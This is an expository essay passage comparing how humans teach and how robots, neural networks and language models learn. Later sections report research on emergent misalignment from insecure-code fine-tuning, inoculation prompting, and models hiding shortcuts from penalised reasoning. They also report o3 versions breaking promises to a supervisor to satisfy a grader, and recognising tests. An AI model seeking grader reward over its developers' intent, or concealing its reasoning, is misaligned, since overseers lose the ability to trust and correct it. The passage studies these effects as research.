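People can also misjudge whether a robot is learning at all. In a second 2026 paper, *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens reexamined the 204 answers along with 816 statements from *Can you see how I learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), in which observers described how they thought the robots were learning. Observers often mistook exploration for aimlessness. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all." Others overlooked gradual improvement, or thought the robot had its priorities wrong. The paper quotes examples of these mistakes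 but doesn't give their frequencies.

The cleaning robot's method of learning makes the mistake easy to understand. Suppose the only reward is +1 for reaching the exit, all the stored values start at zero, and the discount is 0.95. After each step, the robot calculates a prediction error:

Error = reward + 0.95 × stored value of the next step − stored value of this step

It then adds a tenth of the error to the stored value of the step it just took. The first time the robot reaches the exit, the value of the last step rises from 0 to 0.1, and no other value changes. The second time, if it takes the same route, the value of the second-to-last step rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.0095. The information moves back one step with each success. A robot that starts ten steps away therefore learns something each time, but an observer may see it wander as aimlessly as before for several more attempts.

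These observers underestimated how much a robot had learned, the opposite of the mistake the tutors in the previous section made about their pupils. This mistake could also lead to bad teaching, because someone who thinks a robot isn't making progress may tell it to try something else just as it is starting to learn.

Hilpert and colleagues propose that the robot display a signal called Insight, the average absolute size of its last five prediction errors. In simulations of the cleaning task, the signal peaked highest in about the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rewards had visibly increased. The researchers have not yet tested whether the signal helps human teachers.

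One possible problem is that a large error shows surprise, which doesn't always mean progress. In the simulations, vases produced the strongest signal, even late in training, because the robot hit them too rarely to get used to them. If a robot's rewards were partly random, the signal would stay high even after the robot had learned everything it could.

### Machines that expect to be taught

A designer can build a machine to account for how people teach, instead of asking people to understand the machine. In an early attempt, Ouyang and Frank (2017, *Pedagogical learning*) asked 39 people to teach four rules about strings of text, such as "exactly five digits", by giving examples that did or didn't fit.

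People often gave an example that fit the rule and then a slightly changed one that didn't, such as 12345 followed by 1234 for the five-digit rule. Most programs treat examples as independent, so they miss the extra information in such a pair. Human learners sometimes read more into the examples than the teachers intended. Some thought that the digits had to be in increasing order, as they are in 12345.

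Ouyang and Frank then compared a literal learner with a pedagogical learner, which took into account what a helpful teacher would have shown for each rule. The pedagogical learner never did noticeably worse. In one case, the literal learner gave the right rule a probability of 0.25, while the pedagogical learner gave it 0.80. The two learners did equally well when the assumed teacher had an alpha of 1, meaning only a mild preference for the best examples.

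The test was easy, in part because the learners chose among only three rules at a time. All the examples also came from people who were trying to teach, so the experiment couldn't measure how much worse a learner does when it wrongly assumes that its examples come from a teacher. The teachers mislabeled 6.6% of their examples, and Ouyang and Frank suspected that such errors might do more harm to a learner that treats every example as helpful.

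A later method, published by Yuan and colleagues in 2021, applies the idea to programs that learn by adjusting numerical settings. As Sporring describes it, the learner compares the example it received with other labeled examples the teacher could have chosen. When a person corrects an object's outline in an image with a few marks, the rest of the image usually has no labels, so the learner can't make the comparison.

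Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, replaced the human teacher with another program. Two simulated robots stacked three blocks, with 35 possible arrangements as goals. The learner had to infer the goal from the teacher's demonstration. Suppose the red and green blocks are together and the blue one is farther away. If the teacher moves the blue block to the green one, the goal could be to put blue next to green or next to red. If the teacher instead moves the green block to the blue one, leaving red behind, the learner can tell that the goal is to put blue next to green.

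To practice giving clear demonstrations, the "pedagogical" teacher earned extra reward whenever it could infer its goal from its own movements. A "pragmatic" learner did the same exercise with its own movements. The table shows how often trained learners inferred the right goal from new demonstrations.

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
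| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 31% | 75% |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 61% | 76% |
| Pedagogical teacher, literal learner | 50% | 80% |
| Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | 69% | 85% |

Both changes helped, especially when demonstrations were scarce. But unlike the pedagogical learners in the earlier sections, the pragmatic learner had no model of the teacher and did not infer why the teacher had chosen a demonstration. It had only learned to move in ways that made its own goals easier to recognize, which also made it better at recognizing the teacher's. This explains how it could do so well with a teacher that wasn't trying to be clear.

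A machine that assumes people are teaching takes a bigger risk. The pedagogical robot that Milli and Dragan tested in 2019, described earlier, did no better than a literal one, even with people who were trying to teach. This is compatible with Ouyang and Frank's results because their learner had better information about its teachers. Its list of possible lessons came from real lessons people had given, while Milli and Dragan's robot relied on a formula for how people ought to teach. A machine may therefore need data on human teachers before it can safely infer meaning from their choices.

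Researchers have begun to collect such data. A 2024 project called RClicks recorded where people click when they correct the outline of an object, and used the results to predict other people's clicks. But Sporring points out that predicting clicks well doesn't by itself make a program learn better from them. Mirenzi and Admoni's more recent robot addresses the teaching instead, by telling its teachers what they have probably missed.

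A machine could also judge from a person's behavior whether they are teaching. Suppose half of the people showing a task double back at least once, compared with one in twenty of those only doing it. A robot that starts at even odds should put the probability that a person is teaching at 91% if they double back and 34% if they don't. It could then weight the literal and pedagogical readings of the route accordingly, instead of choosing one before the lesson starts.

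## Neural networks and language models as learners

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. Developers train it by showing it examples and, after each small batch, adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced its errors. The network has no list of hypotheses to rule out. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It can also learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning.

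Human teachers usually expect pupils to remember an old topic while they study a new one, and to understand a rule better after more practice. They also expect pupils to interpret an example differently once they know the reason for it. A network that learns by changing its weights can fail to meet any one of these expectations.

### How a new lesson erases an old one

Suppose a leafy tree grows well in a north garden and badly in a south garden. A tiny network has one weight for leafy trees and one for each garden. For a leafy tree in the north garden, its answer is the leafy weight plus the north weight. The right answer is 1 in the north and −1 in the south. All the weights start at 0, and each example changes the weights it uses by:

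[small step] × [right answer − network's answer]

The table shows where the weights end up after long training.

| Training | Leafy | North | South | Answer in the north | Answer in the south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| North, then south | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Both mixed together | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The lessons in the south lower the leafy weight, which the answer in the north depends on, so that answer falls from 1 to 0.25. Computer scientists call this catastrophic forgetting. When the gardens alternate, the changes to the leafy weight cancel out and the garden weights account for the difference between the gardens.

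Repeating an example also changes nothing once the network's answer is right, because the error is then zero.

### Starting with clear cases

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, studied how people order their examples when teaching. They asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant arranged photographs of objects along a ruler from least to most graspable, labeled each one as graspable or not, and then showed the robot as few of the photographs as they thought it needed. The robot followed movement with its gaze, and the participants didn't know that it learned nothing.

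Two cards, one on each side of the dividing line, would have been enough for a learner who considered only graspability, but participants used about eight on average. None of them started at the dividing line. Twenty started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other object. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to begin with clear examples. The researchers classified 14 people as moving from the extremes towards the dividing line and 14 as working along the ruler in one direction. The other three, all from the group allowed to explain their choices to the robot in their own words, showed only graspable objects.

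Khan and colleagues argue that it makes sense to start with the extremes if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. A mug and a bowl slightly too large to grasp may also differ in color, shape and use, and a learner who saw only those two objects could take any of these differences to be the rule. In their model, the learner considers cutoffs on every feature and picks at random among those that fit the examples. Suppose the true cutoff on the relevant feature is at 1/2, on a scale from 0 to 1. After one positive example at a and one negative example at b, the learner misclassifies a new object with probability:

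[(1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c] ÷ [2 × (a − b + c)]

Here c is the total distance between the two objects on the irrelevant features. The next table uses a distance of a third of the scale on each of these features, the average for two objects picked at random.

| Irrelevant features | Error after examples at the two ends | Error after examples right at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | almost 0% |
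| One | 31% | 50% |
| Nine | 44% | 50% |

The pair at the cutoff rules out almost every other cutoff on the relevant feature. But many cutoffs on the irrelevant features still fit, so the learner nearly always picks one of those and does no better than chance. Further examples make the irrelevant features less plausible, which makes examples near the cutoff more useful. This could explain why some teachers moved inwards, although they may also have found it natural to follow the ruler after laying out the cards in order.

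Starting with easy text doesn't reliably help language models learn. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested training text in which each stretch ran from easy to hard. When difficulty was measured by how much a computer could compress the text, the model did 2.2% better than with random order and matched random order's best result in 41.7% fewer steps. Sorting by length also helped, but the other measures of difficulty made little difference or did slight harm. In *Beyond Repetition* (2025), putting simplified text before ordinary writing helped a model with 124 million weights slightly, but the advantage shrank or reversed in one with 256 million. Both of these models are tiny by current standards.

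People can still find a good training order for some machines. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes a study in which non-experts designed a series of tasks for a learning program. The program did better on the final task than one that trained on that task from the start. Language models may be harder to order material for because what is easy for the network can depend on properties few teachers would consider, such as how well a text compresses.

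### Practicing one thing at a time

In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) gave people and neural networks the same task. About 200 adults decided whether to plant trees in a north or south garden. In one garden, only a tree's leafiness determined whether it would grow well, and in the other, only the number of its branches did. Participants had to work out these rules from the rewards.

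Everyone practiced 200 times with each garden. Some people finished with one garden before starting the other, some switched every 20 trees, some switched every two, and the rest had the gardens in random order. The test used new trees and switched gardens at random.

People who had practiced with one garden at a time did best, even though they had switched gardens only once before the test. They scored about half a standard deviation higher than those who had practiced in random order. The random-order group was more likely to use a single rule for both gardens, such as planting any tree that was fairly leafy and branchy overall. If trees are spread evenly across both features, such a rule is right about three-quarters of the time in each garden, so a person could do fairly well without noticing there were two rules.

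The neural network did the opposite. It soon reached nearly perfect accuracy when the gardens were mixed, but its performance dropped to chance after each switch when it trained on one garden at a time. Flesch and colleagues then gave the network a head start by using a second network that had already learned to represent trees by their leafiness and branchiness. This reduced the forgetting but did not eliminate it. Similarly, people who already saw the trees in terms of these two features gained the most from blocks of practice.

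A teacher who had learned from experience that blocks work well would therefore have chosen the wrong order for the network.

Blocked training also helped people in *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, where they read 200 stories and predicted what would happen next. The location of each story indicated which of two patterns it would follow. But when Flesch and colleagues made each gardening rule depend on both features, the order of practice no longer affected people's test scores. They also cite studies in which mixed practice was better for sports, translation and mathematics.

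The human result may arise because people's sense of which garden they are in fades slowly. When the gardens alternate, such a slow signal would blend them together, but in a long block it would have time to settle. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* tested a network with this kind of signal and an additional learning rule.

### Learning from the prompt

Networks can also benefit from seeing examples in blocks when they learn from their prompt. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) used a task in which colored animals belong at particular places on a grid. For example, the color might determine the column and the kind of animal the row. The learner sees 9 of the 25 combinations and has to place the other 16. In an earlier experiment with people, 47 of 58 succeeded when the examples came in blocks,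 such as all the blue animals followed by all the alligators, compared with 36 of 60 when the same kinds of examples were mixed.

A network that learned only by changing its weights remembered the nine examples better when they were mixed, but it couldn't place new combinations whether the examples were mixed or in blocks. Russin and colleagues then trained networks on many related tasks until they could solve a new one from examples in the input, with their weights fixed. These networks placed new combinations almost perfectly when the examples came in blocks, and did worse when they were mixed. Two older language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, also did better when the examples in the prompt came in blocks, though both did well overall.

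The small networks did better with blocks because their earlier tasks had come in blocks. Russin and colleagues confirmed this by changing the training data. In an earlier version of the paper, *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024), they speculated that language models pick up the same tendency from human writing, which usually groups related things together. The researchers did not fine-tune the language models, so the evidence that the two kinds of learning favor different orders comes only from the small networks.

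In-context learning doesn't last. The blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a language model remembers nothing from an earlier conversation unless the model kept notes or someone puts the information back into its prompt.

Successful in-context learning can also prevent more lasting learning. Weights change in response to errors, and a network that can work out the answer from its prompt makes few errors. When Russin and colleagues restricted the small networks' access to the examples in their input, the networks made more errors and learned more slowly, but they remembered more once the examples were gone. People also tend to remember more after learning with a heavier load on working memory. A developer who adds a helpful explanation to every training example might therefore change the model less than expected.

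### An uneven start

An even mix isn't always the best way to train a network's weights either. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. Four solved examples at the start of each sequence showed which task applied. Each network trained repeatedly on the same 20,000 sequences.

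When the two tasks were equally common throughout training, only 22 of 100 networks learned to solve new sequences reliably. The others kept improving on the training sequences but not on new ones, which suggests that they were memorizing answers. When one task made up 90% of the sequences at first and the mix gradually became even, all 100 networks learned both tasks.

The uneven start also made later training more precise. Bruijns and colleagues trained the networks to refuse one task while continuing to do the other. Networks that had started unevenly seldom refused the wrong task, while the successful networks from the even mix often did early in this training.

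To find out why, the researchers disabled one part of each network. In the networks with an uneven start, this reduced accuracy to 2% on copying the first symbol but left it at 99% on copying the last. In the others, accuracy fell on both tasks, to 52% for the first symbol and 43% for the last. An even mix had led these networks to use the same part for both tasks, much as people who practiced with mixed gardens tended to use one rule for both.

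This is compatible with the forgetting that Flesch and colleagues found, because the rarer task always made up at least a tenth of the training and eventually half. A network may benefit from learning one task first as long as its training always includes some of the other. Most of these networks had only two layers, so the result may not hold for large language models.

### Bad examples and the reasons for them

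A language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples can learn far more than the skill its developers intended to teach. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers that contained insecure code. The models then also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It did not occur when the training code was secure, or when the request gave an educational reason for the insecure code.

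The models' behavior would make sense if they were inferring what sort of assistant writes such answers. Suppose a learner initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the assistant in the examples is malicious. A malicious assistant puts a security hole in its code half the time, and a helpful one does so by mistake one time in a hundred. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. But if the user asked for insecure code to use in a class, both kinds of assistant would provide it, so the probability would stay at 1%.

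This would be an inference about whoever wrote the answers, and even a literal learner could make it. A pedagogical learner would also consider why the developer chose these examples. The results don't show that the models did either of these things.

A simpler explanation is that training changes a model less when the model already does what the examples show. If a model gives insecure code a 90% probability when someone asks for it, the error is 0.1. If it gives insecure code a 1% probability when nobody has asked, the error is 0.99, so the example pushes the weights about ten times as hard.

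*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests a method that asks for the unwanted behavior during training and removes the request afterwards. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model did not show emergent misalignment when they tested it without an instruction or with one to be helpful, honest and harmless.

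The model had still learned the bad behavior. The instruction "You are evil" easily brought it out, and both "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" did so to some extent.

The tiny network from the start of this section can behave the same way. Suppose one weight represents how much it misbehaves by default, and another represents the effect of the training prompt. Its tendency to misbehave is the default weight without the prompt, and the sum of the two weights with it. The default weight starts at 0, and training continues until the tendency reaches 1.

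| Prompt used in training | Tendency after training, without the prompt | Tendency after training, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| One that had no effect beforehand | 0.5 | 1 |
| One that had already raised the tendency to 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |

In the last row, training only has to add 0.2, and half of that goes to the weight for the prompt. The network then behaves well by default but badly when the prompt returns, even though it has no model of why it was trained.

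The effect of "You write secure code" also fits this explanation better. A learner that understood it should be malicious only on request would have no reason to misbehave when told to write secure code. But training could have linked the misbehavior to any mention of writing code.

Both explanations could be partly right, because how strongly a prompt elicits a behavior may depend on what the model infers from the prompt. An experimenter could separate them by comparing two sets of prompts that elicit the behavior equally strongly before training, only one of which explains why the developer wants the examples. If the prompts with the explanation prevented more of the later misbehavior, that would be evidence that the model was using the developer's purpose.

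### Feedback about the wrong thing

Developers also train language models by rewarding or penalizing the models' behavior. Like the people who trained the virtual dogs, developers may intend a penalty as a message, but the model learns from whatever the penalty applies to.

Suppose developers want to penalize a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally apply the penalty to the reasoning it writes out as it works. The model could then avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts, while taking as many as before. The developers would also lose evidence about how the model was working, just as a teacher who took marks off when students admitted confusion would lose evidence about what they understood.

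A model might also learn to aim for whatever earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so they gave the copies no behavior to imitate. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking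 a promise to its supervisor.

The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

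The late version of the model was honest when its documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, but seldom when only the leadership wanted honesty. Its written reasoning often showed that it was choosing what the grader would reward.

The researchers also tested arbitrary choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or leadership as training went on, though this trend was stronger in some sets than in others. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

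Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because models sometimes recognize such a conflict as a test and choose what seems likely to satisfy the testers.

The late version's choices depended on what its evaluator wanted, whereas the cooperative learner in rational pedagogy wants to know what the teacher is trying to convey. A model can correctly predict what its grader will score highly and still do something its developers don't want. OpenAI's released o3 may behave differently, since these versions had no safety training.

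Further training may not solve the problem. If developers penalize a model for breaking promises, it may learn only that this grader penalizes broken promises in this kind of task. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Inoculation prompting, which openly asks for a behavior, can partly help because it reduces the difference between what developers request and what the grader rewards. But Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained this way can still generalize badly.

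### Teaching the reasons

Developers have started to give their models more reasons for how they should behave. *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. It kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter.

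Knowing the reason for an answer can help a human learner with cases that the examples left out. A pupil who understands why 4.8 is larger than 4.63, and hasn't just memorized the answer, can compare decimals of any length. But a network could learn to repeat a reason without using it, because training it to write an explanation doesn't necessarily change what it does in other situations.

In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, documents about coding style said that the leadership had its preferences because code that is easy to debug builds trust. The later versions of o3 still often sided with the grader. This result is a small warning about training on reasons, but it wasn't a test of it, since no comparison group had documents without the reason and the style choices were arbitrary.

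A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same good behavior but give only one the reasons for it. Both copies would then face cases in which the rule and the reason lead to different actions. For example, both might learn to refuse requests for insecure code, and one might also learn that the purpose is to protect people from attacks. If a teacher then asked for a flawed program so that a class could practice finding the flaw, a copy that had learned only the rule would probably refuse, while one that had learned to use the reason should help. The experimenters could also vary which answers each copy predicts the grader will reward, to check that its answers don't simply follow that prediction.
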